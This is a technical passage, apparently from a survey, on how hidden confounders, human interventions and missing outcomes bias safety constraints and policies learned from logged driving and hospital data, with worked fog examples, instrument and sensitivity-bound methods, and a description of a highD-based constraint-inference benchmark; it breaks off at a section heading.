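In the example, A is 1 for a slow trip and U is 1 for a foggy one. The true effect of slowing down, β, averages −5.5 points. Fog adds 18 points of risk to a fast trip and 9 to a slow one, so δ averages 13.5. The share of foggy trips is 0.9 among slow trips and 0.1 among fast ones, so κ is 0.8. The fitted coefficient is −5.5 + 13.5 × 0.8 = 5.3, as before. (Simple averages are correct here because the split between fast and slow trips is equally uneven in both kinds of weather.)

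The bias disappears if either δ or κ is zero. Worn tyres cause crashes, but if the driver doesn't know about them and drives as usual, κ is zero. Being late makes a driver hurry, but if it affects crashes only through his speed, δ is zero. Neither factor distorts the weight on speed, so to avoid this bias an engineer only needs to record factors that both influence how people drive and affect crashes other than through speed.

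The bias grows as drivers become more likely to slow down in fog than in clear weather. If 60% of drivers slowed down in fog and 40% did so in clear weather, κ would be 0.2 and the coefficient would be −2.8, which has the right sign but is about half the true effect. When the shares pass about 70% and 30%, the sign reverses. A log from drivers who ignored fog would give the right weight, but those drivers would crash more often.

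### When somebody steps in

Logged outcomes can also mislead even when the log includes every feature. A safety driver may take over before a self-driving car crashes, or a clinician may treat a patient before he collapses. The log then records a safe outcome for a dangerous state.

Suppose a state would lead to a violation with probability p if nobody intervened, and a supervisor prevents a fraction q of these violations. The logged violation rate is then p(1 − q). For example, a self-driving car approaches 1,000 junctions at high speed and would collide at 200 of them, but the safety driver sees most of these collisions coming and prevents 190. The car also approaches 1,000 junctions slowly and would collide at 25. The safety driver prevents only 5 of these because nothing looks wrong until it is too late. The log therefore records 10 collisions at high speed and 20 at low speed, even though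 the high-speed approaches would cause more collisions without the safety driver.

| Approach | Collisions without a safety driver | Collisions prevented | Collisions in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 200 (20%) | 190 | 10 (1%) |
| Slow | 25 (2.5%) | 5 | 20 (2%) |

The learner will estimate that fast approaches are half as risky as slow ones, when they are eight times as risky. The order is reversed because people react most often to danger they can see, so the safety driver prevents a larger fraction of collisions at high speed. If the driver prevented the same fraction at every speed, the risks estimated from the log would all be too low by the same factor, but their order would be correct.

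Recording more features won't correct these labels. The log accurately records what happens to a car with a safety driver, but the engineer wants to know what would happen to the car alone, and the log doesn't contain the collisions the driver prevented. Many of the mislabelled states are safe-but-infeasible, as in Xue and colleagues' example of the stopped robot.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) shows how many potential collisions a log can omit when human operators take over from self-driving cars. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix with a trained operator at the wheel and 65,000 miles without one. The cars had 18 actual contacts, from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to collisions that set off airbags. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found 29 more contacts. A log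 of actual outcomes would omit these 29, which are more than 60% of the total and include five of the eight most serious events, those with actual or expected airbag deployment.

The missing contacts were of a different type from the recorded ones.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, such as another car turning across the road | 1 | 14 |
| Other | 3 | 13 |

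An operator can presumably brake for a car that turns across the road, but can do little when their own stopped car is hit from behind. Actual collisions would therefore be almost all rear-end, and a learner trained on them would have little evidence for putting weight on features that predict angled collisions.

Marking every takeover as a violation would teach the learner that some harmless states are dangerous. In Waymo's simulations, more than 99.9% of takeovers would not have led to contact. For example, Schwall and colleagues describe a car that slows for a pedestrian near a crossing, and an operator who sees that the pedestrian doesn't want to cross and takes over to resume the original speed.

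The simulations are better evidence, but they are also uncertain because they depend on predictions of how other people would have reacted to a car that behaved differently. Waymo's models gave only one reaction per situation, and a slightly slower reaction could turn a near miss into a contact.

In hospitals, treatment has the same effect as a takeover. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, consider scores that rate how ill a patient is, some of which are weighted sums of measurements. Researchers often learn such a score by labelling each patient by whether a bad outcome, such as septic shock, followed. If doctors always recognise and treat a certain group of high-risk patients in time, few of them have the bad outcome, and the learner scores their symptoms as low-risk. This does little harm while the doctors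 continue as before, but if another hospital uses the score to decide whom to treat, its staff may leave such patients untreated.

### When the log omits outcomes

A log may contain no outcome for some decisions. Suppose a dispatcher receives 1,000 requests for lorries to cross a mountain pass in snow. The 200 lorries with winter tyres each have a 2% risk of an accident, and the other 800 each have a 15% risk. She lets only the 200 with winter tyres go, and the log doesn't record tyres. The log will contain about four accidents in 200 snowy trips, or 2%. A new policy that sends every lorry across would have about 124 accidents in 1,000 trips, or 12.4%.

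Every outcome in this log is correct, and no one prevented an accident during a trip. The log has many trips in snow, so an engineer who checks coverage of the recorded features will find nothing wrong. If the log recorded tyres, the fault would be an ordinary gap in coverage, because the engineer could see that no lorry without winter tyres had made those trips.

Incident reports are also unreliable because a violation enters the log only if somebody notices and reports it. Suppose drivers tailgate on 5% of trips on each of two roads. Cameras record 80% of cases on the first road, while passengers report 10% of cases on the second. The logged rates are 4% and 0.5%, so the learner will treat the first road as eight times as dangerous.

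A new policy trained on this log will prefer the second road. If all the traffic moves there, reported violations will fall by almost 90% even though drivers tailgate just as often. The operator may take this as proof that the constraint works. As with takeovers, a uniform reporting rate would preserve the order of the risks, but the engineer would have to correct the threshold.

### Experts who see more than the log

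Hidden factors can also mislead methods that learn from demonstrations, even though these methods don't use crash labels. The hurried driver's ideal is (0.7, 0.5). On a clear day the rule is u + v ≤ 1, so he drives at (0.6, 0.4), the permitted point closest to his ideal. If the safe limit on u + v in fog is 0.6, the closest permitted point is (0.4, 0.2), so he drives there instead.

If the log comes from a foggy month and omits the weather, the tangent method will infer that u + v must never exceed 0.6, even though that limit doesn't exist on a clear day.

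If the log includes trips on both clear and foggy days, a learner that must permit every demonstrated point will set the limit at 1. It will attribute his slower trips to carelessness or chance and permit a sum of 1 in fog, missing the stricter limit he was obeying. If half his trips were in fog and the learner averages them all, it will get (0.5, 0.3) and set the limit at 0.8, which is too strict on clear days and too lenient in fog.

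Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest, but the dataset omits blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the doctors chose badly, although the data are equally consistent with every doctor being right. A policy trained on the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

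### The front car's tail light

Bareinboim and colleagues use an example with even simpler data. Drones film a motorway from above, and a program learns from the footage how to follow another car. The driver behind watches the front car's tail light and accelerates only if the front car isn't slowing down, but the drones can't see the light.

Let U be 1 if the front car is slowing down, which happens half the time, and let X be 1 if the driver behind accelerates. The outcome Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1, that is, if the driver accelerates when the front car isn't slowing down or doesn't accelerate when it is. The expert always drives this way, so Y is always 1. The reward is αY, where the learner knows only that α is positive.

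The inverse reinforcement learning method looks for the policy that compares best with the expert under the least favourable α. It has to predict how each policy would perform, and goes wrong as follows:

1. In the log, Y is 1 whenever the driver accelerated and also whenever he didn't.
2. The learner concludes that Y will be 1 whatever a policy does, so every policy appears to match the expert.
3. It may therefore choose to accelerate every time.
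4. In reality, this is right only when the front car isn't slowing down, so the policy earns 0.5α and the expert earns α.

Copying the expert's recorded actions is no better. He accelerated half of the time, so the copy accelerates at random and also earns 0.5α, as does every policy that can't see the light. The learner therefore couldn't have found a better policy, but it could have dangerously misjudged how safe its policy was. If we count each wrong response as a violation, the log contains none, so every policy seems perfectly safe even though each would respond wrongly half of the time.

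In this example, the linear approach fails because the learner mispredicts the new policy's feature expectations from the log, not because the weights are wrong. The reward is linear in the recorded feature Y, so a policy whose true average of Y matched the expert's would do as well as the expert. Running the new policy would immediately reveal the error.

Adding other measurements doesn't necessarily help. In an earlier version of the example, from *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) gave the learner a variable that summarises the speeds and positions of both cars. A perfect copy of the expert's recorded behaviour still scored 0.5, compared with the expert's 1, because the learner could not infer from this variable the state of the light, which the expert had seen. They also prove that copying would work if the light influenced the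 driver but had no effect of its own on the outcome, which is the case where δ is zero in the omitted-variable formula.

Even the expert can't observe some hidden factors. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats these separately, as noise that affects both the state and the action. For example, a gust of wind might push a car sideways and jerk the steering wheel at the same time. A learner that compares the recorded steering with the recorded movement will then misjudge the effect of steering, even though the driver wasn't responding to anything missing from the log.

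### Why more data and more caution don't help

With the 2,000 trips in the fog example, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of driving slowly runs from 3.2 to 7.4 points. With 200,000 trips in the same proportions, it runs from 5.1 to 5.5 points. The true effect is −5.5 points, so the larger log only narrows the interval around an estimate with the wrong sign.

The log looks even better for the front car. In 1,000 recorded encounters, the driver accelerated about 500 times and held back about 500 times, without one wrong response. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate of each action should be below about 0.6%, but it is 50% for a policy that can't see the light.

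Sometimes even an unlimited log can't distinguish good experts from terrible ones. Suppose that 10% of the trips in a log are slow and that nobody knows how often there was fog. The drivers may slow down only in fog, in a place where 10% of days are foggy. Or they may slow down only in clear weather, in a place where 90% of days are foggy. The second group does the opposite of the first in every situation, but their logs are the same. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such pairs exist if three conditions hold:

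- the hidden factor doesn't affect how the state changes;
- it has at least as many possible values as there are actions;
- the learner knows neither the reward nor how often each value occurred in the log.

The first policy in the pair is optimal under one possible reward and the worst possible under another, so copying the wrong policy could be catastrophic.

The pessimistic methods described earlier don't solve the problem either, because they raise the estimated risk of actions that are rare in the log. In the fog example, fast and slow trips are equally common. The 95% upper bounds on their crash rates are 4.8% for fast trips and 10.6% for slow ones, so with a limit of 6%, the engineer would still approve fast driving and reject slow driving. Fast driving in fog, which ought to cause concern, makes up only 5% of the log. If the log recorded the weather, a pessimistic method might raise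 the estimated risk of this rare combination, but without the weather it can't distinguish these trips from other fast trips.

Pessimism can increase the error. If 90% of the trips were in clear weather and drivers behaved as before, only 18% of trips would be slow, so a penalty on rare actions would push the policy further towards driving fast.

Keeping the new policy close to the logging policy has the same weakness. The copy of the expert behind the front car accelerates exactly as often as he does, so any divergence computed from the recorded data is zero, yet the copy still responds wrongly half the time. Offline methods of this kind guard against errors from scarce data, but not from hidden confounding. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* therefore keeps the usual pessimism and adds a separate penalty for the uncertainty that hidden confounders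 cause.

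## What can be done about confounded logs?

If the log of 2,000 trips had included the weather, an engineer could have found the true effect of slowing down with simple arithmetic. Without weather data, the engineer can still find it if something unrelated to fog also influenced the drivers' speed. Otherwise, the engineer can only calculate how wrong the estimate might be. The answer becomes less exact as the engineer makes fewer assumptions.

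### Recording the missing factor

Once the weather is in the log, the engineer can compare trips in the same weather and then average over how often each kind of weather occurs:

P(crash if every trip is slow) = Σᵤ P(u) · P(crash | slow, u),

where u is the weather. This is adjustment, and it gives the true risks from before, 5.5% for slow trips and 11% for fast ones.

We can get the same result by weighting each trip by 1 divided by the probability that a driver would choose that speed in that weather. In clear weather 10% of drivers slow down, so a slow trip gets a weight of 10, while a slow trip in fog gets 1/0.9, or 1.11. The 91 crashes on slow trips then count as 1 × 10 + 90 × 1.11 = 110 crashes in 2,000 trips, or 5.5%. These are importance weights with the weather included in the state.

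The adjusted effect of slowing down is −5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −9.7 to −1.3. The interval is wide because the estimate relies heavily on the 100 fast trips in fog. If every driver slowed down in fog, there would be no such trips, and we could not estimate the risk of driving fast in fog even if the log recorded the weather.

The record also has to be accurate. If it gives the wrong weather for a random 10% of trips, adjusting for the recorded weather lowers the estimate from +5.3 points to +1.1, so slowing down still looks harmful.

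Adjusting for everything in the log would be a mistake too. Fast drivers brake harder, so comparing only trips with equally hard braking would hide part of the harm speed does. The engineer should adjust for the causes of the driver's choice of speed, but not for its consequences.

Copying an expert requires more than estimating a risk. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the hidden tail light, prove when a causal diagram alone guarantees that a learner can match an expert's performance. The new policy must have access to measurements that block every route by which a hidden factor links the action to the outcome. If the log records fog that the car can't detect, an engineer can calculate the 5.5% and the 11%, but the car can't copy the habit of slowing down in fog.

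### Reconstructing the factor from the trip

Sometimes the rest of a trajectory reveals the missing factor. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, consider hidden factors that stay the same for a whole trajectory, such as a patient's genetic condition. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the trajectories by how their states change after each action.
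2. Use the size of each group to estimate how common each value of the hidden factor is.
3. Estimate the new policy's value separately in each group.
4. Average these values, weighted by group size.

The method requires long trajectories and the number of groups, but it doesn't require knowing which group is which. For any two values of the factor, some action must also lead to noticeably different next states, and the log must contain that action often enough under both values.

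Kausik and colleagues tested this method on a simulator of sepsis treatment after removing each patient's diabetes status from the data. They also hid glucose levels while grouping the patients, because those would have revealed who had diabetes. Over 30 trials with 60-step trajectories, the method did much better than methods that ignored the confounder. A standard grouping algorithm with random starting values generally did worse than theirs, so the result depends on grouping patients correctly. Fog that comes and goes during a trip would violate the method's assumption that the confounder stays constant.

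### Measuring how much is missing

Engineers won't record a confounder they haven't thought of, such as fog. One warning sign of a missing confounder is that experts act differently in states that look identical in the log, as with the doctors whose choice of treatment depended on an unrecorded blood pressure. Benac and colleagues measure this with Minimum-Perturbation Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MP-IRL).

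MP-IRL first learns one reward for all trajectories from the log and then freezes it. It then fits a separate correction to the reward for each trajectory, keeping the corrections as small as possible while making the experts' actions nearly optimal. The average size of the corrections measures how much information the experts may have had that is missing from the log.

The tests used navigation tasks, a simulator of cancer treatment and real intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. The last two columns of the table give the share of expert actions that the learned reward explains. For navigation, this share covers only the places where the hidden information matters.

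| Data | What the learner sees | Size of correction | Explained by shared reward | Explained with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact | Position | 1.2 | 67.9% | 99.6% |
| Navigation, two hidden facts | Position | 2.7 | 59.4% | 97.1% |
| Cancer simulator | All features but one | 0.54 | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 1.65 | 87.9% | 96.3% |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 5.63 | 63.2% | 89.4% |
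| Intensive care | Time only | 13.66 | 54.8% | 90.2% |

Within each dataset, the correction is larger when the learner has less information. Its size depends on how useful the missing information is as well as on how many features are missing. In the intensive-care data, giving the time-only version extra features that barely predict treatment reduced the correction only from 13.66 to 13.56. Correction sizes can't be compared across datasets because they depend on the scale of the rewards and on how the method represents the corrections.

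The method's corrections could also help an engineer decide where an extra sensor would be useful. In the time-only version of the cancer simulator, the largest corrections were near months 3, 9 and 22, where the shared reward explained the treatment poorly.

But MP-IRL assumes that the experts were nearly optimal, so it will attribute a careless doctor's choices to missing information. It also can't determine whether the missing information affects the outcome, so it would flag a driver's unrecorded lateness even when the lateness causes no bias.

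### Using an instrument

If nobody can record or reconstruct the confounder, an engineer can look for an instrument, which is something that changes the action but affects the outcome only through it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* lists three conditions for an instrument Z:

- Z is independent of the hidden confounder;
- Z influences the action;
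- Z has no direct effect on the outcome.

In the linear model from before, Y = α + βA + δU + noise, where A is the action and U the confounder. We can estimate β in two stages:

1. Fit A using only Z, and use this fit to predict A for each trip.
2. Fit Y using the predicted A instead of the real one.

The predicted A varies only with Z, which is unrelated to U, so the omitted-variable bias is zero. If Z is either 0 or 1, the two stages reduce to a ratio:

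β = (average Y when Z = 1 − average Y when Z = 0) / (average A when Z = 1 − average A when Z = 0).

Suppose a fleet's app picks half of all trips at random and asks the driver to slow down. The log records the message but not the weather. Drivers who don't get the message behave as before. The message raises the share of drivers who slow down from 10% to 20% in clear weather and from 90% to 100% in fog.

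| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Trips | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Slow trips | 1,000 (50%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Crashes | 129 (6.45%) | 118 (5.9%) |

The ratio is (5.9 − 6.45)/(0.6 − 0.5) = −5.5 points, which is the true effect, although the engineer never learned which trips were in fog.

With 2,000 trips in each group, the estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from about −21 to +10 points. The interval is this wide because the message changed the driver's speed on only one trip in ten. The engineer would need about 15,000 trips per group to conclude that slowing down helps.

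A weak instrument also magnifies any breach of the third condition. If the message makes drivers more alert and so prevents crashes on 0.5% of trips whatever their speed, dividing by 0.1 turns this into an error of 5 percentage points. Random choice makes the message independent of the fog, and the engineer can check from the log that it influences speed, but not that it has no direct effect on crashes.

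The ratio also averages the effect of slowing down over only the trips that the message changed. Suppose the message raises the share of slow trips to 50% in clear weather and to 100% in fog. Most of the changed trips are then in clear weather, where slowing down helps less, and the estimate is −2.8 points.

Instruments that nobody randomised are harder to defend. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of fuel prices, which affect airline ticket prices but not people's desire to fly. Fuel prices would be a poor instrument for the fleet, however. Higher prices might make motorists drive more slowly, but they also keep other cars off the road, which directly changes the risk of a crash.

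### Instruments over many decisions

Fu, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes*, extend the approach to logs in which every decision has its own instrument. They combine it with pessimism about poorly covered actions, and prove that the learned policy's loss of reward shrinks roughly as 1/√(NT), where N is the number of trajectories and T is the number of decisions in each, so longer records help as much as more patients do. The proof assumes that a hidden factor at one step affects later steps only through the recorded state, which rules out persistent factors such as fog that lasts an hour.

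An instrument can come from the trajectory itself. In the earlier example, a gust of wind pushes a car sideways and jerks the steering wheel. If a gust's influence lasts at most k steps, what happened more than k steps ago is independent of the present gust. But it still helps predict where the car is now, so it can serve as an instrument for the present state.

DML-IL, the algorithm in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, uses this idea to copy an expert in two stages:

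1. Fit a model that takes a trip up to k steps ago and generates possible continuations up to the present.
2. Train a policy to predict the expert's action from these generated histories instead of the recorded ones.

The recorded continuation includes the effect of the gust that also disturbed the action, but the generated one doesn't. Because the policy uses the history, it can also partly infer things the expert saw that are missing from the log.

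The experiments included a ticket-pricing problem and three simulated robots. The robots' experts knew a changing target speed that was missing from the data, and noise affected both states and actions. Trained on 40 trajectories of 500 steps each, DML-IL came closest to the expert's reward. In the pricing problem, ordinary imitation did little better than acting at random, whether or not it used the history. DML-IL's advantage faded as the noise lasted longer. At k = 20 in the pricing problem, it was about as good as an earlier method that handles the noise but ignores what only the expert saw.

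The method needs k, or an upper limit on it, which generally can't be verified from data. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the expert's intended action, and according to the paper, healthcare data often don't meet this condition. More data won't close the whole gap between the learner and the expert, because the bound on the lost reward includes a term for what the expert knew that the history doesn't reveal. This term grows with the square of the trajectory's length.

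### Bounding the answer

Without a weather record or an instrument, the engineer can assume a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influences the drivers. Kausik and colleagues use a common sensitivity model, which compares odds. The odds of an action are the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it. The model requires that

1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given state and hidden factor) / (odds given the state alone) ≤ Γ.

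The sensitivity parameter Γ is 1 if the drivers ignore the hidden factor. In the fog example, half of all trips are slow, so the pooled odds of slowing down are 1 to 1. The true odds are 9 to 1 in fog and 1 to 9 in clear weather, so Γ is 9.

If p is the share of trips with a given action, the correct weight for each of those trips lies between

1 + (1 − p)/(Γp) and 1 + Γ(1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.5 and Γ = 9, the weights lie between 1.11 and 10. These were the true weights for fog and clear weather, but the engineer no longer knows which trip gets which weight. The worst case for slow driving gives all 91 crashes a weight of 10 and the other 909 slow trips a weight of 1.11, so the risk is 910/(910 + 1,010), or 47%. The best case reverses the weights, and the risk is 1.1%. For fast trips, the same calculation gives a risk between 0.4% and 26%.

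We can narrow these ranges a little by requiring the slow trips' weights to add up to 2,000, because the weighted slow trips have to represent all 2,000 trips. This rules out the most extreme combinations of weights and leaves 5.1% to 45.5% for slow trips and 2.1% to 19.0% for fast ones. Each range includes the true risk, which is 5.5% for slow trips and 11% for fast ones, but the ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from the log which speed is safer.

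The table shows how the narrower ranges depend on Γ, ignoring sampling error.

| Γ | Weights | Risk if every trip is slow | Risk if every trip is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9.1% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 6.8% to 13.7% | 2.9% to 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.33 to 4 | 6.1% to 18.2% | 2.5% to 7.6% |
| 5 | 1.2 to 6 | 5.5% to 27.3% | 2.3% to 11.4% |
| 9 | 1.11 to 10 | 5.1% to 45.5% | 2.1% to 19.0% |

If Γ is set below about 2.4, the ranges no longer overlap, and fast driving wrongly appears safer. With a 6% limit on crash risk and Γ set to 2, the engineer would approve fast driving and reject slow driving, just as if there were no hidden factor. The ranges contain the true risks only if Γ is at least 4.8.

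The engineer can't get Γ from the log, which shows only the pooled odds. The engineer could ask drivers how often they slow down in fog, or look at a recorded factor, such as darkness, and judge whether anything unrecorded could matter more. Benac and colleagues mention that econometricians have long used recorded factors in this way to reason about unrecorded ones. The reliability of the calculation that follows depends on how good the engineer's judgement is.

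### How the error grows over a trip

A single decision involves one hidden factor, but small errors accumulate over a long trajectory. Kausik and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this accumulation. Their proof uses two environments that produce identical logs.

Suppose that in two environments, a hidden coin flip at each step determines whether a certain action leads to a good state, with a reward of 1, or a bad state, with a reward of 0. In the first environment, the flip is favourable 40% of the time, and the logging policy takes the action 60% of the time when the flip is favourable and 40% of the time when it isn't. In the second environment, the flip is favourable 60% of the time, and the logging policy takes the action 40% of the time when the flip is favourable and 60% of the time when it isn't.

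In both logs, the policy takes the action with a favourable coin on 24% of steps and with an unfavourable coin on another 24%, so the action seems to work half the time. But over 100 steps, a new policy that always takes the action would collect a reward of about 40 in the first environment and 60 in the second. A Γ of only about 1.6 is enough to produce this difference. Without a limit on Γ, the difference can approach the full 100.

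If Γ is 1 + ε and the trip has H steps, the unavoidable error grows in proportion to εH. The error of their methods is at most proportional to εH², so a better guarantee might be possible.

One of these methods, by Kausik and colleagues, searches for the worst transition probabilities consistent with both the log and Γ, and calculates the new policy's value under them. An earlier method, confounded fitted Q-evaluation, can assume a different worst case at every step. Kausik and colleagues' method uses the same transition probabilities throughout, which makes the bound tighter if the environment doesn't change over time. On a 4-by-4 grid with eight steps and Γ from 1 to 50, their lower bound was at least as tight as the earlier one in all 16 states. They also trained a policy to raise its own lower bound. In states too far from the goal to reach it in eight steps, this policy cautiously headed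 for a corner.

These bounds require that hidden factors have no memory. If a factor persists, the recorded state no longer contains everything that determines what happens next, so the log is misleading even if the driver ignores the fog. A standard estimator can then be badly wrong even when Γ is 1 and the log is unlimited. Kausik and colleagues construct a case in which the true value grows in proportion to H but the estimate grows only like log H. Grouping the trajectories helps only if the factor stays the same throughout each one.

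### Assuming no limit at all

Causal-DQN, the algorithm in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), does not use Γ. It uses the recorded result whenever the demonstrator took the action being evaluated. Otherwise, it assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst next state.

The bound is exact for the driver who reacts to a hidden tail light. He accelerated half of the time and always responded correctly, so the bound for a policy that always accelerates is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 correct responses per encounter, which is what that policy would achieve. The bound works less well for the foggy trips, where the worst case is a crash on every trip in which the driver chose the other speed. The risk is therefore at most 0.5 × 3.8% + 0.5 × 100% = 51.9% for fast driving and 54.6% for slow driving. Both limits are correct, but a learner that chooses the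 lower one will drive fast.

Li and colleagues tested Causal-DQN on 12 Atari games. The demonstrator saw the whole screen, while the learner saw only part of it. In Pong, for example, the demonstrator hits the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner can't see the opponent, so shots to the centre look better than they are.

Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 over the 12 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score. The standard algorithm averaged 0.10 with the same demonstrations and 0.13 when it learned by playing the games with part of the screen hidden. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games. It won Pong by 21.0 points, while the standard algorithm lost by 20.8. In Seaquest it scored 980 points, below the demonstrator's 1,412.

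The large advantage partly reflects the design of the test. Li and colleagues hid parts of the screen that the demonstrator watched but may not have needed. They say the opponent's position in Pong, for example, isn't necessary for winning. Fog, by contrast, changes the risk, so a policy that can't detect it is at a disadvantage. Each agent also trained for only a million steps, but the version that learned by playing usually began to improve after three million. Causal-DQN collected new data from the demonstrator throughout training, which isn't possible with a fixed log.

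### From a bound on cost to a linear constraint

None of these methods learns a constraint. Kausik and colleagues estimate values and improve policies, MP-IRL learns rewards, and DML-IL, Causal-DQN and the methods of Fu and colleagues learn policies. Constraint learners, such as the ICRL method of Malik and colleagues, infer limits on recorded states and actions without allowing for hidden confounders. No published method seems to learn constraints while allowing for hidden confounders, although one could exist under another name. An engineer who wants a linear constraint from a confounded log would have to derive it from a bound.

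Suppose the log gives a cost for each trip, which in average weather is u + v, with a limit of 1. Fog adds 0.5 to the cost, and drivers keep further back in it. In a regression of fog on u and v, let the coefficient of v be −0.8 and that of u zero. By the omitted-variable formula, the fitted weight on v approaches 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, while the weight on u is correct. A least-squares fit always passes through the averages of the data. If the drivers average (0.4, 0.3), their average cost is 0.7 and the fitted rule is

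0.7 + (u − 0.4) + 0.6(v − 0.3) ≤ 1, or u + 0.6v ≤ 0.88.

This permits a driver at (0.6, 0.45), whose true sum is 1.05.

Suppose the engineer judges that fog adds at most 0.6 to the cost and that the coefficient of v lies between −0.8 and 0. The bias is then between −0.48 and 0, so the true weight on v is between 0.6 and 1.08. Using 1.08 in the same formula gives u + 1.08v ≤ 1.024. Any policy that satisfies both rules also satisfies u + v ≤ 1. The driver at (0.6, 0.45) fails the second rule. Requiring both rules also excludes some safe policies, such as one at (0.85, 0.1).

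So uncertainty about one weight turns one flat boundary into two, and the safe set stays convex. Ten uncertain weights can produce up to 2¹⁰ boundaries, one for each combination of extreme values, but a linear program can represent them all with a few extra variables.

The engineer also has to know the new policy's feature expectations, and confounding affects those as well. The points that CoCoRL uses are still correct, because they are averages of what the demonstrators did. But the engineer can't reliably predict from the log where a new policy will lie relative to the hull of those points. For each face of the hull, the engineer would need an upper bound on the new policy's weighted sum of features. Kausik and colleagues' method could supply one if we treat the weighted sum as a negative reward, provided that the features depend only on recorded states and actions. The bounds would have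 to be recalculated for every candidate policy, because the worst transition probabilities for one policy may not be the worst for another.

A constraint built this way can be valid and still point in the wrong direction. Suppose the limit on crash risk in the fog example is 20% and Γ is 5. If a policy drives fast on a share q of its trips, the upper bounds in the table require

11.4q + 27.3(1 − q) ≤ 20,

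so q must be at least 0.46. Every policy that satisfies this has a true risk of at most 11%, well within the limit. But the constraint forbids driving slowly on every trip, which is the safest policy of all.

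## What have tests on real driving and hospital records shown?

Researchers have tested most of the methods so far in grids, on simulated robots or on computer-generated data. Records of real behaviour are a harder test, because nobody knows the exact rule a driver or doctor was following. One study deals with this by adding an artificial limit to recorded motorway traffic. Another learns a constraint from intensive-care records without knowing the true one.

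### Driving through recorded traffic

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a driving simulator from highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories that drones recorded above German motorways. They cut the recordings into 3,041 scenes, each shorter than 1,000 time steps. In each episode, the simulator picks a random car from a random scene. The learner controls that car, starting at its recorded speed, and has to reach a destination in time without colliding or leaving the road. The other vehicles follow their recorded trajectories.

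Liu and colleagues don't say whether those vehicles can react to the learner, but their description implies that the vehicles can't, because the only randomness it mentions is the choice of scene. If so, when the learner slows down to keep its distance from the car ahead, the car behind won't brake as a real driver would, and could hit it. The learners did have trouble avoiding collisions, especially under the distance limit, and the replay may be part of the reason.

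At each step, the learner receives 76 numbers computed by CommonRoad-RL, a toolkit for training driving policies. They describe the learner's car and the traffic in a limited area around it, and include the car's speed and its distances to nearby vehicles. The paper doesn't list all the numbers, and its appendix gives the total as 78 instead of 76.

The benchmark has two constraints. The car's speed may not exceed 40 m/s (144 km/h), and its distance to other vehicles may not fall below 20 metres. Both apply at every step and are linear, the first with weight only on speed and the second only on distance. The learner has to find which features matter and where the threshold lies.

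### Why 40 m/s and 20 metres?

Liu and colleagues chose both limits by experiment rather than taking them from traffic rules. They set each limit so that a program trained without it would often break it and a program trained with it could mostly comply.

The researchers first tried speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to those in most countries. But many recorded cars were already faster than 35 m/s at the start of the scene, so the learner broke the limit before it could act. They also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres. At the average speed of about 30 m/s, 60 metres is the two-second gap usually advised. A program given this limit often drove off the road to keep its distance.

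At 30 m/s, the chosen 20 metres is a gap of only two-thirds of a second, so a learner can obey the limit perfectly and still tailgate by ordinary standards. The limits are also the same in all conditions, although the paper's motivation is that people keep further from lorries and slow down on crowded roads. The benchmark doesn't test whether a method can learn limits that vary with conditions.

### Who drove the demonstrations?

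Liu and colleagues made the demonstrations by training a program to drive under the true limit, recording its trips and discarding every trip that broke the limit. They point out that the exact constraints of human drivers are unknown, so human trips couldn't be used to check whether a learner had found the right ones. The human drivers supply only the surrounding traffic and the starting conditions. Later descriptions can mislead, as when Subramanian and colleagues write of human driver trajectories, although they prepared their data in the same way.

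Discarding trips that break the rule removes some scenes from the demonstrations entirely. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) note that even with the chosen limits, some cars break the rule in their starting state. The demonstrator can't comply in those scenes, so the filter removes all of its trips there. The learner still encounters those scenes, and each one counts as a violation whatever it does.

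The published violation rates therefore can't reach zero. If 10 of every 100 scenes started with a violation, a learner with a 24% violation rate would have broken the limit in 14 of the other 90, or about 16% of the scenes where it could have complied. The paper doesn't report the actual share of scenes that start with a violation.

Some of the human trips break the limits, so using them as demonstrations would have caused a different problem. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such violations on a simulated robot, including them in 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations. The learners committed more violations as that share rose, and maximum-entropy ICRL was the most robust of the four methods.

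### How often the learners broke the limits

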